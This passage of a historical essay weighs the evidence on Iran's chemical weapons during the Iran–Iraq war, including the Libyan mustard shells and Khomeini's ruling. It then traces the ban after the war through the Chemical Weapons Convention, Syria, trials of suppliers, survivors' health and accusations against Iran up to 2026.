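Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister for the Revolutionary Guards, gives a later starting date. He told the journalist Gareth Porter that he had proposed work on chemical and nuclear weapons to Ayatollah Khomeini in 1984, and that Khomeini refused. *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law* (Simonen, 2017) retells his account. After the gas attack on Sardasht in June 1987, Rafighdoost went ahead anyway, and by September his staff were making the chemicals for two kinds of mustard. He said they never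 loaded any into weapons.

Iran gave other governments a similar account. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in late 1997 and sent its first declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, in three instalments between June 1998 and March 1999. Such declarations are confidential, but Iran reportedly declared production facilities and no munitions. Its ambassador in Geneva, Mohammad Reza Alborzi, told the other members in November 1998 that the Council's inaction had left Iran "no alternative but to seek an effective means of deterrence", and that Iran had ended the programme after the ceasefire.

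In 2004, Iran told the United States, in answer to its questions, that it had made 20 tonnes of sulphur mustard, the agent Iraq used, and four tonnes of nitrogen mustard, a related blistering agent, in 1987 and 1988. Iran said it had stored both in barrels at two sites and destroyed them between 1990 and 1992, and that they "were never weaponized".

If these figures are right, Iran's entire output was less than one per cent of the 2,540 tons Iraq declared using in the war, and about a quarter of what the CIA thought Iraq had fired or dropped in February and March 1986 alone.

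Iranian officials have given different accounts of whether Iran produced chemical weapons during the war. In 1999 Alborzi and Mohammad Javad Zarif, later Iran's foreign minister, wrote that Iran had stopped the "difficult and costly mass production of chemical weapons" when the war ended. In 2003 Khamenei, by then supreme leader, said that even under Iraqi gas attack "we did not produce chemical weapons". Both statements could be true only if the two ambassadors counted barrels of chemical agent as weapons and Khamenei did not.

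### The shells in the Libyan desert

In November 2011 and February 2012, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, Libyans found two hidden stores of mustard munitions that his government had never declared. The stores held 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs with about 1.3 tonnes of agent, according to Iran Watch's *Compliance With the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2022), a set of excerpts from a State Department report. The State Department gives the shells' calibre as 130 millimetres, while Brill's first Wilson Center article gives it as 155 millimetres.

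The cases carried Persian markings. One marking, "65-01", probably refers to the first month of the Iranian year 1365 (March–April 1986). That is before Iran said it started production, and before the Iraqi assessment that Iran had nothing effective. But the date could belong to an empty shell that was filled a year or more later, so it does not prove that Iran lied about when production began.

The Iran Primer records that American diplomats told the OPCW that the writing on the boxes made the shells "clearly of Iranian origin". The boxes alone would be weak evidence, since Iran could have packed captured Iraqi shells in its own crates. The bombs are harder to explain as captured weapons because, as Brill notes, Iranian troops never overran an Iraqi military airfield. He adds that Iran was eager to prove Iraq's guilt and would surely have shown the UN teams any stock of chemical shells it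 had captured.

The find also seemed to confirm newspaper reports from late 1987 that Iran had traded chemical weapons to Libya, which was losing a war in Chad. American officials believed that Iran had received sea mines in return, while Egyptian intelligence told Iraq that Iran had received Scud missiles. Brill observes that each government named the item that would be most dangerous to itself. Libyan forces reportedly dropped some of the Iranian bombs on Chadian troops, with little effect.

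Some of the evidence does not fit the reports of a 1987 swap. When the shells turned up, one American official thought that Iran might have sold them to Libya after its war with Iraq, and another said that Libya had acquired them over many years. In 2014, Eisenstadt still called the reports of a swap unsubstantiated. Iran never answered the OPCW's request to all members for information about the munitions. *United States Unilateral Actions and Unsubstantiated Allegations*, an Iranian paper from 2021, rejected American charges in general terms.

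The find changed the American assessment. In Iran Watch's *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2011), written three months before the first discovery, the State Department said it had too little information about Iran's chemical activity before the treaty. By 2022 it had concluded that Iran had filled and possessed chemical munitions, and had developed chemical mortar rounds, artillery shells and bombs during the war. Iran very likely did fill and possess chemical munitions, which contradicts its claim that it never put its mustard into weapons. The Libyan shells cannot show whether Iran fired chemical munitions at Iraq.

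### Did Iran use gas?

Zanders wrote in his introduction to the subject on The Trench that there was no independently verifiable account of an Iranian chemical attack. The only evidence is Iraqi records, some injured soldiers and some mortar rounds. Halabja is not evidence of an Iranian attack, because Iraq alone was responsible for the gas there.

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of Iraqi military intelligence. Up to early April 1987 it had noted at least four Iranian attacks with CS, a tear gas, the first in 1983. Between 9 April 1987 and 28 May 1988 it recorded six attacks with mustard, one with phosgene (a choking gas used in the First World War) and one with a gas it could not identify. Its officers thought that Iran was short of raw materials or of casings to fill, and that it kept little ammunition near its guns for fear of Iraqi aircraft and artillery.

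UN specialists investigated the first of these claims in the spring of 1987. Iraq alleged mustard and phosgene attacks east of Basra on 10, 11 and 12 April, took the team to five sites and showed it 130-millimetre shells that it said were Iranian. Laboratory analysis found no mustard in the shells and no chemical-resistant coating. The soldiers in the Baghdad hospital were really injured, but the team could not determine how and plainly suspected that Iraq's own gas was the cause. The State Department's 2022 report says a UN delegation found traces of mustard in shells of this calibre. Brill's more detailed account of the UN findings contradicts this, so the State Department's version is probably a mistake.

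In July 1988 Iraq presented 141 81-millimetre mortar rounds that it said its troops had captured. Some were rusty and leaking, and none of those inspected had markings that identified their origin. Iran's 2002 letter to the United Nations quotes the specialists' findings that a detector reacted to blister agent in the crates, but that analysis of liquid from one round could not confirm any chemical agent. The liquid contained water and thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard agent that also forms when mustard breaks down in water. The specialists thought it theoretically possible that somebody had mistakenly filled the rounds with the watery by-product of making mustard. Iraq said it had no 81-millimetre mortars, but the specialists noted that its 82-millimetre mortars could fire the rounds.

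In its letter, Iran treats all this as a sign that Iraq had staged the evidence. Later tests make that less likely. Iraqi chemists at the Samarra complex examined a captured shell and found mustard whose composition differed from their own. Their government kept the result classified instead of publishing it. In 1991 UN inspectors found 165 mortar rounds of the same calibre at Samarra, filled with mustard that contained more impurities than Iraq's usually did. Iraq had held the rounds for years by then, but it is hard to see why it would have made an unusually impure batch to frame Iran and then left it in storage. Iran probably made these rounds, but that does not show whether it fired others like them.

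Injuries among Iraqi soldiers can't establish whether Iran used chemical weapons either, because Iraq's own gas also injured them. Iraqi pilots sometimes hit their own side, the wind blew gas back over Iraqi lines, and munitions leaked. In June 1985 the Iraqi army gassed one of its own regiments in a drill meant to rid the men of their fear of chemical agents. Brill thinks it safe to assume that Iraq lost far more men to its own gas than to Iran's.

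Former Iraqi generals disagree about whether Iran used gas. Eisenstadt writes that front-line officers interviewed after 2003 knew of no Iranian gas attacks. Brill quotes one Republican Guard general who said that Iran began using gas "in a limited manner" in 1987, and an artillery commander who was sure Iran had used it but had no first-hand experience of it.

The main dispute is over how far to trust the Iraqi files. Eisenstadt, a military analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argues that they deserve more attention because they were secret and meant to inform Iraqi forces of what the enemy could do. Brill gives them weight partly because they contain no claim that Iran used gas first or gassed Halabja. Zanders answers in a 2019 preface on The Trench that "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity", and that Iraqi officers may have blamed Iran for their own accidents.

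Iraq's secret documents were not always honest. In one internal assessment after the war, Iraqi officials wrote that both countries had used chemical weapons "in a limited way", which they must have known was false of Iraq. But Iraq's wartime reports recorded few Iranian chemical attacks and explained at length why Iran could not carry out more, which an officer inventing attacks for propaganda would hardly have done.

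Zanders also differs less from the other two than it first appears. According to Simonen, Zanders judged in 2001 that Iran had probably used gas sporadically, perhaps phosgene and mustard. Some American accounts went much further. The paper in the *Congressional Record* that blamed Iran for deaths at Halabja also claimed that Iran used tabun from 1984 and sarin a few years later. That sequence roughly matches Iraq's own history, and no other evidence on record supports it for Iran.

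Iran may also have fired captured Iraqi shells, perhaps as early as 1984, without any decision by its government. Iran probably made a handful of small gas attacks in 1987 and 1988. Even if every entry in the Iraqi files is accurate, they record eight Iranian attacks with something stronger than tear gas, while Iraq declared using more than 101,000 chemical munitions during the war.

### Too little, too late

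A lack of means would explain most of Iran's behaviour. It would have led to no real chemical attacks before about 1987, a few weak ones afterwards and a lot of bluffing throughout, which is roughly what happened. Zarif and Alborzi admitted in 1999 that Iran's "relatively primitive" capabilities had been no match for Iraq's.

Brill objects that mustard is an old and fairly easy technology that a country could acquire well within the time Iran had. Eisenstadt makes a similar point about munitions. Iraq bought about 40,000 artillery shells and 7,500 casings abroad between 1981 and 1984 and converted them, which is not difficult for an army that cares little about safety. Zanders argues that fighting with gas also requires trained crews, supplies, protective equipment and commanders who know when to use it, and that Iraq took years to put these together despite its head start. Iran could well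 have had mustard shells in 1987 without being able to fight a chemical war.

Still, lack of means does not fully explain Iran's restraint. If Iran was filling shells and bombs for Libya in 1987, it could have kept them for itself. By the CIA's figures, Iraq's clumsy attacks in early 1986 used about 12 kilograms of agent per casualty. At that rate, Iran's 24 tonnes would have caused about 2,000 Iraqi casualties, too few to change the war but enough for Iraq to notice. Iraqi intelligence recorded no chemical attacks on that scale.

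Iran's late start also makes its conduct from 1983 to 1986 poor evidence of moral restraint. It had no chemical weapons to use in those years, and Brill notes that it could only gain by condemning gas. The relevant evidence comes from 1987 and 1988, when Iran was making mustard gas, probably trading it and perhaps firing small amounts.

### Khomeini's ruling

Iranian officials most often attribute Iran's restraint to a fatwa, a religious ruling, in which Khomeini forbade chemical weapons. Nobody has published its text. By Rafighdoost's account, Khomeini told him in 1984 to produce gas masks and the antidote atropine instead of weapons. In 1987 Khomeini repeated that making such weapons was forbidden, whether for the battlefield or for cities, and asked what would distinguish him from Saddam Hussein if Iran made them. Rafighdoost took this as a ruling that bound the whole government.

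The lack of a written text does not prove that Khomeini made no ruling, because in Shia Islam an oral decree has the same standing as a written one. Eisenstadt suggests that Iran may have kept the ruling secret to avoid undermining its threats, then let word of it leak out to repair the damage the threats had done to its image. Khomeini's published speeches show a strong dislike of weapons of mass destruction, but Simonen warns that the sources for his private instructions are all on the government's side.

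Rafighdoost began making mustard gas within months of the conversation he describes, although he was the minister who said he was bound by the ruling. This is the main difficulty with his version, under which Iran would have made none.

A narrower ban that covered only use would be consistent with the barrels. A book the Iranian army published in 1985 took this position, saying that Muslims could make chemical weapons for deterrence and defence but could not use them to destroy people or crops. But the same book says that Muslims must use them once the enemy does. On that reading, Iran should have retaliated as soon as it could.

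Khomeini's doctrine left room for exceptions. In 1988 he wrote to Khamenei that the government could suspend even the pilgrimage to Mecca, one of the most important religious duties, if the country's interests required it. Several senior clerics called his conduct of the war unlawful, but they could not overrule him. It is uncertain how much he was still deciding in 1987, when he was ill and under pressure from the army and the Guards.

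Iran's leaders had religious doubts about missile attacks as well as chemical weapons. Their doubts about missiles affected how Iran retaliated but did not stop it. Hassan Rouhani, later president, recalled in 2008 that because of these doubts Iran at first did not answer Iraqi air raids on its cities. Khomeini then allowed retaliation on condition that Iran announce the attacks on Arabic radio so that people could leave. Iran went on to fire about 320 rockets and 120 Scuds at Iraqi cities and towns, killing and wounding more than a thousand civilians.

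The best argument that the ruling had an effect is that it slowed the programme. If Khomeini did turn Rafighdoost away in 1984, his refusal may have delayed the programme by up to three years, and principle would be part of the reason the capability came so late. However, according to American and Iraqi records, the programme had been under way since 1983, and Iran was certainly trying to buy precursors in the meantime. Khomeini may have delayed production without stopping the purchases. Only Iranian records could show whether he did, and they remain closed to outside researchers.

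### The victim's advantage

Iran had few friends during the war, and Iraq's use of gas was one of the few subjects on which other governments had to listen to it. Iran publicised every attack on its people, denied that it was making gas, and kept any use of its own small enough to deny, as a government trying to protect that advantage would. Mousavi's quick correction in December 1987 makes the most sense in this light. So does Iran's silence about the Libyan shells, because Iran still presents itself at the OPCW as the "biggest victim of chemical weapons", including in its reply to American criticism (Iran, 2025). Its critics now accuse it of gassing its own protesters, according to FDD (2026).

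Iran had joined the Geneva Protocol without a reservation, and Simonen concludes that any use of gas by Iran would have violated it. But Eisenstadt says Iran shared the common view that a state could retaliate in kind. Iran might have won that argument, but it would have had to make it while asking the Security Council to condemn Iraq under the same treaty.

Iraq wanted the two sides to be seen as equally guilty of using chemical weapons. At a recorded meeting on 19 July 1987, the day before the Council adopted resolution 598, one of Saddam Hussein's advisers argued that both countries had used them. Saddam's deputy, Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, proposed bringing eyewitnesses to prove it. After Halabja, an unsupported American accusation against Iran helped produce a resolution addressed to "both sides", and a confirmed Iranian attack would have helped Iraq much more.

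This explanation does not fit well with Iran's repeated threats, which hurt its image. Being seen as the victim was also becoming less useful. Iran's complaints had led to several condemnations but no penalty for Iraq, so Iran had less to lose by 1987, when it says it started making mustard agent. The wish to remain the victim can explain why Iran hid its programme, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving the agent in barrels while the army was collapsing in the summer of 1988.

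### Masks and missiles

An army that uses gas needs protection from it, because the wind can change and the enemy can retaliate with gas. Iran began the war with almost none. In April 1984 it ordered 5,000 respirators from an East German company for $12 each, but they turned out to be half-masks with goggles for paint sprayers, Zanders reports on The Trench. South Korean masks that Iran had bought earlier fitted loosely and lasted 15 minutes in the field. The Guards who handled unexploded Iraqi bombs for the UN team in March 1984 wore household rubber gloves.

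If poor protection was holding Iran back, its restraint should have weakened as its equipment improved. There is a little evidence that it did. UN specialists noted better protection in 1986 and 1987, and an Iranian prisoner told the Iraqis that every battalion now had a chemical group and every division a chemical regiment. The first mustard attack that Iraqi files attribute to Iran dates from April 1987. But Iraq was gassing Iranian soldiers whether they retaliated or not, so their lack of masks was a weak argument against retaliating at the front. The argument was stronger for Iran's cities, because Iran started making gas masks at home only in April 1988 and could not have protected the population of Tehran.

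By the end of the war, Iran's strongest reason for restraint was the fear that Iraq would put gas in its missiles. Iraqi missiles began hitting Tehran in February 1988, and about a quarter of the city's people left. A government with this fear might risk firing a few chemical mortar rounds at the front, which it could deny, but it would avoid a large chemical attack and become more careful as the missiles fell. Iran's behaviour fits this explanation better than the others.

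According to Khomeini's biographer Baqer Moin, whom Eisenstadt quotes, the Revolutionary Guards asked to use Iran's chemical weapons as the front gave way in May and June 1988. Rafsanjani, by then acting commander-in-chief, persuaded Khomeini that this would lead Iraq to fire more missiles at Tehran, possibly with chemical warheads. Press reports from December 1987 that the military wanted to use gas make the request more believable, but the account of Khomeini's decision depends on Moin. If he is right, Khomeini refused because of how Iraq might retaliate, which suggests he did not think religious law had already settled the matter.

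Fear of escalation had not stopped Iran from firing missiles at Iraqi cities, even though Iraq had more missiles. Iran's leaders must therefore have thought a gas attack on Tehran would be far worse than one with explosives. They could not know that Iraq probably had no chemical warheads for its missiles yet.

Iraqi officers had the same fear, warning in one assessment that Iran was likely to use chemical weapons against Iraqi cities, "especially Baghdad", which is much closer to the border than Tehran is. Iraq kept using gas anyway, probably because its leaders knew Iran could do little in return.

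## The ban after the war, 1989–2026

There is good evidence that the ban on chemical weapons recovered after the 1980s, but also that some of the damage lasted. Less than five years after the end of a war in which Iraq had used gas almost without penalty, 130 governments signed a treaty that bans even owning chemical weapons. Syria's government later gassed its own people, both before and after it joined the treaty. In November 2026 Israel accused Iran, whose soldiers had been Iraq's main target, of preparing to use chemical weapons.

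### The Paris conference

President Reagan proposed an international conference on chemical weapons in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 1988. The next day the House of Representatives passed the Iraq sanctions bill that his administration opposed. France offered to host the conference, and delegates from 149 states met in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989.

The participating states, including Iraq, adopted a final declaration by consensus. They reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, condemned the use of chemical weapons, expressed concern about recent violations and urged negotiators in Geneva to finish a full ban. They did not say who had committed the violations.

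Iraq could have blocked any text that named it, so the declaration probably had to leave Iraq out to be adopted. As a result, it did Iraq no harm. Arab delegations posed a more serious challenge to the ban by objecting to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Their argument gave governments a reason to keep gas openly, whereas a government that denies using gas leaves the rule in place. Egypt has stayed outside the later treaty largely for this reason.

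### What the Chemical Weapons Convention changed

Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a full ban for more than a decade. Iraq's attacks made the talks more urgent, but the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987. In May 1991 the United States dropped its plan to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons and gave up the right to retaliate with them. Its troops had just fought Iraq, expecting gas attacks that did not happen.

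Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in September 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It closed most of the legal gaps that had helped Iraq.

| Gap in the 1980s | Under the CWC | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| States could legally make and own gas | Members may not make, hold or transfer it, and must declare and destroy what they have | A member can hide weapons it has not declared |
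| Many states reserved a right to retaliate in kind | The ban on use applies in all circumstances, without reservations | States outside the treaty keep their old reservations |
| The Protocol may not have covered civil wars | Members may not use gas against anyone, including their own citizens | Police may still use tear gas |
| No permanent inspectors | The OPCW inspects declared sites, and any member can demand an inspection elsewhere | No member has ever demanded one |
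| No penalties | Members can suspend a violator's rights and refer grave cases to the UN | Serious penalties still depend on governments and the Security Council |

The treaty also covers much of the trade that supplied Iraq. Its lists of controlled chemicals include thiodiglycol, from which Iraq made mustard, and phosphorus oxychloride, from which it made tabun. Members must declare plants that make more than a set amount of these chemicals, and inspectors can visit them. A state could still buy precursors through front companies, but its purchases would leave more records than those of Iraq's pesticide business did in 1982.

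Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly thirty times what Iraq said it had used in the war. The United States destroyed the last of these declared stocks in July 2023. The treaty has 193 members, and 157 of them took part in its annual conference in November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed the treaty, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified it.

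These numbers are the best evidence that the ban recovered. The United States and Russia spent many years and a great deal of money destroying weapons that the Protocol allowed them to keep. They had probably come to see their old stockpiles as more trouble than they were worth, which made the decision easier. But governments that considered the ban dead would hardly have let foreign inspectors into their chemical plants.

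The treaty's formal rules for finding hidden weapons are strong. An accused state cannot refuse a challenge inspection requested by another member, though it can negotiate over what inspectors see inside the site. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Governments have avoided requesting these inspections, probably because a request might expose their intelligence sources and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them.

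The treaty changed much less about punishment. The OPCW has no power to impose sanctions or use force. Its members can take away a violator's vote, recommend joint measures and send the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against an ally.

### The region after the war

Iraq lost its chemical weapons because it invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons and sent inspectors to destroy them.

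Other countries in the region kept or expanded their programmes. While delegates were meeting in Paris, the United States was accusing Libya of building a gas factory at Rabta with a West German company's help. The West German government doubted the charge at first, but a German court later imprisoned the company's head. Libya made about 25 tonnes of mustard before it renounced its programme in 2003. Syria built a much larger stock, mainly as a counterweight to Israel.

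It is hard to say how much Iraq's impunity contributed to Syria's programme, which dates from the 1970s. Syria's rivalry with Israel would have existed without Iraq's example. But Iraq showed that a country could buy a poison gas factory abroad and use the gas for years without losing its suppliers, which must have made such programmes look less risky.

The effect is easier to trace in Iran because its leaders described it. In October 1988 Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said the war had shown that "the moral teachings of the world are not very effective" once fighting becomes serious. He concluded that Iran should equip itself with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. But Iran says it destroyed its mustard agent within four years of that speech. It then joined the CWC and accepted inspections.

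Iranian officials still speak of the treaty with distrust. In November 2025 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told the other members that it could succeed only "without double standards" (*Statement by H.E. Dr. Seyed Abbas Araghchi*, 2025). He also called it the most successful disarmament treaty. Iran's experience led it to demand more from international guarantees, but not to leave the treaty. Whether Iran has complied with the treaty is disputed.

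### Syria

Syria's civil war was the first major test of the new rules. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would be "a red line" for the United States. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while other early counts were in the hundreds.

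A UN team was already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of gas. It worked under the investigative power that the General Assembly had created in 1982 and, like the team of 1984, could establish whether someone had used gas, but not who. It found clear evidence of sarin and described the rockets and their flight paths in enough detail for readers to draw their own conclusions about who had fired them.

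Obama prepared to bomb Syria. The British House of Commons voted against taking part, and Obama then asked Congress for approval but seemed likely to lose the vote. Before it took place, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the last of them out in June 2014. The threat of bombing led Syria to give up most of a large arsenal, even though Obama might not have been able to carry it out. It worked partly because Russia, Syria's protector, preferred disarmament to an American attack.

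But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces soon began dropping chlorine from helicopters. Syria could legally own chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, but not use it as a weapon. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a research centre in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

The Security Council went further over Syria than it had over Iraq. In September 2013 it decided to impose measures if Syria failed to comply with the disarmament agreement, and in 2015 it created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The team blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also found that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Russia and China vetoed sanctions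 in February 2017, and Russia ended the team's mandate that autumn by vetoing its renewal.

Other governments then acted outside the Council. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and in April 2018 it bombed Syrian sites again, this time with Britain and France. That June, members of the CWC voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

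Syria was therefore punished more for using gas than Iraq had been, though not enough to make it stop. In the 1980s Iran had no powerful allies, and hardly any government able to punish Iraq wanted to. Syria had a protector on the Security Council, but it also had enemies strong enough to bomb it. Those enemies opposed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, for many other reasons, so their willingness to bomb Syria is weak evidence that they would have punished an ally for the same attacks.

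Under Assad, Syria kept chemical bombs through more than a decade of inspections as a member of the OPCW. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors look for what he hid. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

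Accusations against other countries have mostly had little effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the US State Department concluded that Russia had twice used chemical weapons in assassination attempts, against the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Britain and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia. Western governments imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats, but Russia kept its Security Council seat and veto. The United States (2025) also told the OPCW that Sudan had used chemical weapons, and welcomed Sudan's decision to set up its own committee to investigate the charge.

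### Did the norm survive?

The political scientist Richard Price is the best-known defender of the view that the ban survived the war. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) treats the ban as a shared understanding that governments maintain through what they say as well as what they do. On this view, a violation alone does not show that a rule has lost its force. The violator's explanation and the responses of others matter more. A government that hides an attack, denies it or claims a special exception still treats the use of gas as something that needs an excuse. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it wrote that a state confirms a rule if it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule.

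Iraq's behaviour fits this well for most of the war. Its officials denied using gas, lobbied to keep Iraq's name out of UN texts and blamed Iran for using gas first. Nobody argued at the Security Council that gas was an ordinary weapon. In July 1988, however, Tariq Aziz publicly defended Iraq's right to use "all means". By then Iraq was winning and had seen that admitting to gas use would have few consequences. His excuse that Iran had used gas first still showed some respect for the ban, but much less than a denial would have.

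Price's critics doubt that such respect protects anyone. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro compared the rules on gas, submarine attacks and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. He found that each country's military habits and plans explained restraint better than the strength of the rule did. Michelle Bentley argues in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2016) that politicians use the taboo for their own ends. Traditional realists say that states enforce a ban when it suits their interests.

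American officials had known since 1983 that Iraq was using gas, yet in 1988 the Reagan administration opposed sanctioning Iraq for it. American interests changed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Bush administration then cited the gassing of the Kurds, which was already known, as a reason to confront Saddam Hussein.

Governments' interests explain enforcement well, but they explain less well why Iraq's supporters condemned the gas attacks at all, since doing so irritated a government they were trying to help. If they had considered gas an ordinary weapon, they could have said nothing, as they did about most of Iraq's shelling. Interests also do not easily explain why nearly every government has since given up the right to own chemical weapons, including many that faced no pressure to do so.

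Denial can also undermine a ban, which is a difficulty for Price's argument. When Iraq denied gassing the Kurds in 1988, it promised the United States that it would obey the law, and US officials could welcome that promise without asking for anything more. Russia could repeat Syria's denials in the Security Council. Both governments acknowledged the rule by denying that they had broken it, and their denials helped them escape a penalty.

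In September 2013 Price argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the ban did not depend on an American strike against Syria. Events since then partly support him. Syria went on using gas, but other armies did not use it on anything like Iraq's scale, even in long and brutal wars. The taboo may explain this less than the fact that gas has limited value against troops who have masks and can disperse. The evidence suggests that Iraq's impunity did not make gas acceptable, but the people most at risk of a gas attack still could not count on anyone to stop one.

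### Trials and lawsuits

Courts eventually punished a few people. In December 2005, Dutch judges sentenced Frans van Anraat, who had sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised this to 17 years, and the supreme court took off six months because the case had lasted so long. The case covered attacks on Iranian towns as well as on Iraqi Kurds. The first court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he knew what his chemicals were for. It also held that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds, but acquitted him of complicity in the genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent.

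An Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid to death in June 2007 for genocide in the Anfal campaign, and again in January 2010 for the attack on Halabja. Iraq hanged him eight days after the Halabja verdict. The court never reached a verdict on Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons, because Iraq hanged him in December 2006, during the Anfal trial, for killings in the town of Dujail. No Iraqi official seems to have stood trial for gassing Iranians, who were the largest group of victims.

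Survivors have had mixed results in civil courts. In 2013 a court in The Hague ordered van Anraat to pay €25,000 to each of a group of survivors. In the United States, Kurdish survivors and relatives sued Alcolac, a Maryland company whose thiodiglycol had reached Iraq. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2011, holding that they had to show the company had acted with the purpose of helping Iraq commit the crimes, and that knowledge of the crimes was not enough. Few suppliers could be held liable under that test, since most were only trying to make money.

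Iran wants further cases. In his November 2025 speech, Araghchi asked Germany and other countries to investigate companies and individuals that had helped Iraq's programme. The Iranian embassy in Turkmenistan published a version with several lines that the OPCW's copy lacks. In them, he welcomed the conviction of one Dutchman but called it "the tip of the iceberg", and urged Germany to release the results of its past investigations. *Iran urges European accountability in Saddam's chemical weapons program* (2025), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that he had also stressed the Netherlands' responsibility.

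Iran has a political interest in these demands, but the request to open the files is reasonable. UN inspectors deliberately left company names out of their published history, so national investigations are one of the few ways historians could learn who sold what. Many of the people involved are old or dead, so new inquiries are now more useful for the information they could uncover than for any likely punishment.

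### The survivors

Mustard gas damages people for decades. In a 2003 study, Khateri and colleagues examined the records of 34,000 Iranians 13 to 20 years after exposure. They found lung damage in 42.5 per cent, eye damage in 39.3 per cent and skin damage in 24.5 per cent. Most of the damage was mild. Iran had registered these people as victims, so the figures probably overstate the risk for people who were only lightly exposed.

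The lungs cause the most lasting trouble. Many patients have scarring and narrowing in the smallest airways, which traps air and leaves them short of breath. A chest X-ray can look normal, so a doctor unfamiliar with mustard gas may miss the damage. Treatment can relieve the cough and breathlessness but cannot repair the airways. In a smaller group, the surface of the eye breaks down years after exposure, sometimes after a long period with few symptoms.

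Cancer was harder to study because it takes so long to develop. A 2013 study by Zafarghandi and colleagues followed more than 7,000 exposed Iranian veterans and a similar number who had not been exposed for about 25 years. Cancer was roughly twice as common in the exposed group. The study did not establish a higher risk for any one type of cancer, possibly because there were too few cases of each.

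Doctors know less about survivors of nerve agents. Many victims at Halabja breathed both mustard and a nerve agent, and nobody measured how much of either they received. Iraqi Kurds also had far less access to specialists than Iranian veterans did, so the best studies describe only some of the people Iraq gassed.

Survivors' groups made treatment of long-term effects their main request in *The rights and health of victims of chemical weapons* (Chemical Weapons Victims Association, Sarin Victims Association and Tehran Peace Museum, 2025), a joint statement to the OPCW's annual conference. They wrote that national medical services struggle to understand and meet survivors' needs. At the same conference, Araghchi complained that American sanctions obstruct survivors' access to medicine. The complaint has some basis, because banks and suppliers often avoid Iranian business altogether even though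 the sanctions formally exempt medicine.

### The accusations against Iran, 2018–2026

The United States has for years accused Iran of breaking the CWC. The April 2022 US finding, reproduced by Iran Watch, rests on three grounds: Iran never declared the chemical weapons it sent to Libya in the 1980s, its full holdings of riot-control agents, or full details of its chemical weapons production facilities. The shells found in the Libyan desert strongly support the first ground. None of the three by itself shows that Iran has been making chemical weapons in recent years.

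In mid-2025 the American ambassador to the OPCW made a newer charge, saying that Iran has an active programme to turn pharmaceuticals into weapons (Shampaine, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*). She cited leaked Iranian documents in which a military university describes grenades designed to spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic that acts on the central nervous system. American concerns began in 2018, and in 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the Shahid Meisami Group, an Iranian organisation that it says tests and makes such agents.

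These drugs are meant to knock people out, but they can kill in an enclosed space or at a high dose. They are far better suited to riots and raids than to a battlefield. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, cites allegations that Iran used poisonous chemicals on protesters in January 2026, but says only that it "may have" done so. Members may use declared tear gas for policing, so whether Iran broke the ban would depend on which chemical was used.

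Iran (2025) called the American and Israeli charges fabricated and said that OPCW staff had confirmed the peaceful nature of its chemical industry in hundreds of inspections. Those inspections are some evidence, but they cover sites that Iran has declared, so they could not rule out weapons work at a military laboratory that inspectors had never visited. Iran also accused the United States of developing weapons from psychoactive and opioid drugs. Araghchi added that the United States was years behind in destroying its stockpile, although it had finished more than two years earlier.

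Iran won a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for 2026 to 2028 despite the American objections. Iran pointed out that regional groups choose the Council's members and that the Asian group had picked it unanimously. A state accused of violating the treaty therefore helps decide how the organisation handles accusations. The Council has 41 members, though, so Iran can't block a decision by itself.

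On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Farajvand (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Hadi Farajvand*, told the Executive Council in March that the two countries had struck during serious negotiations and hit non-military targets. The war made it harder to know what Iran possesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* warns that continuing operations may complicate damage assessments, and that someone could steal or accidentally release Iran's dual-use chemicals.

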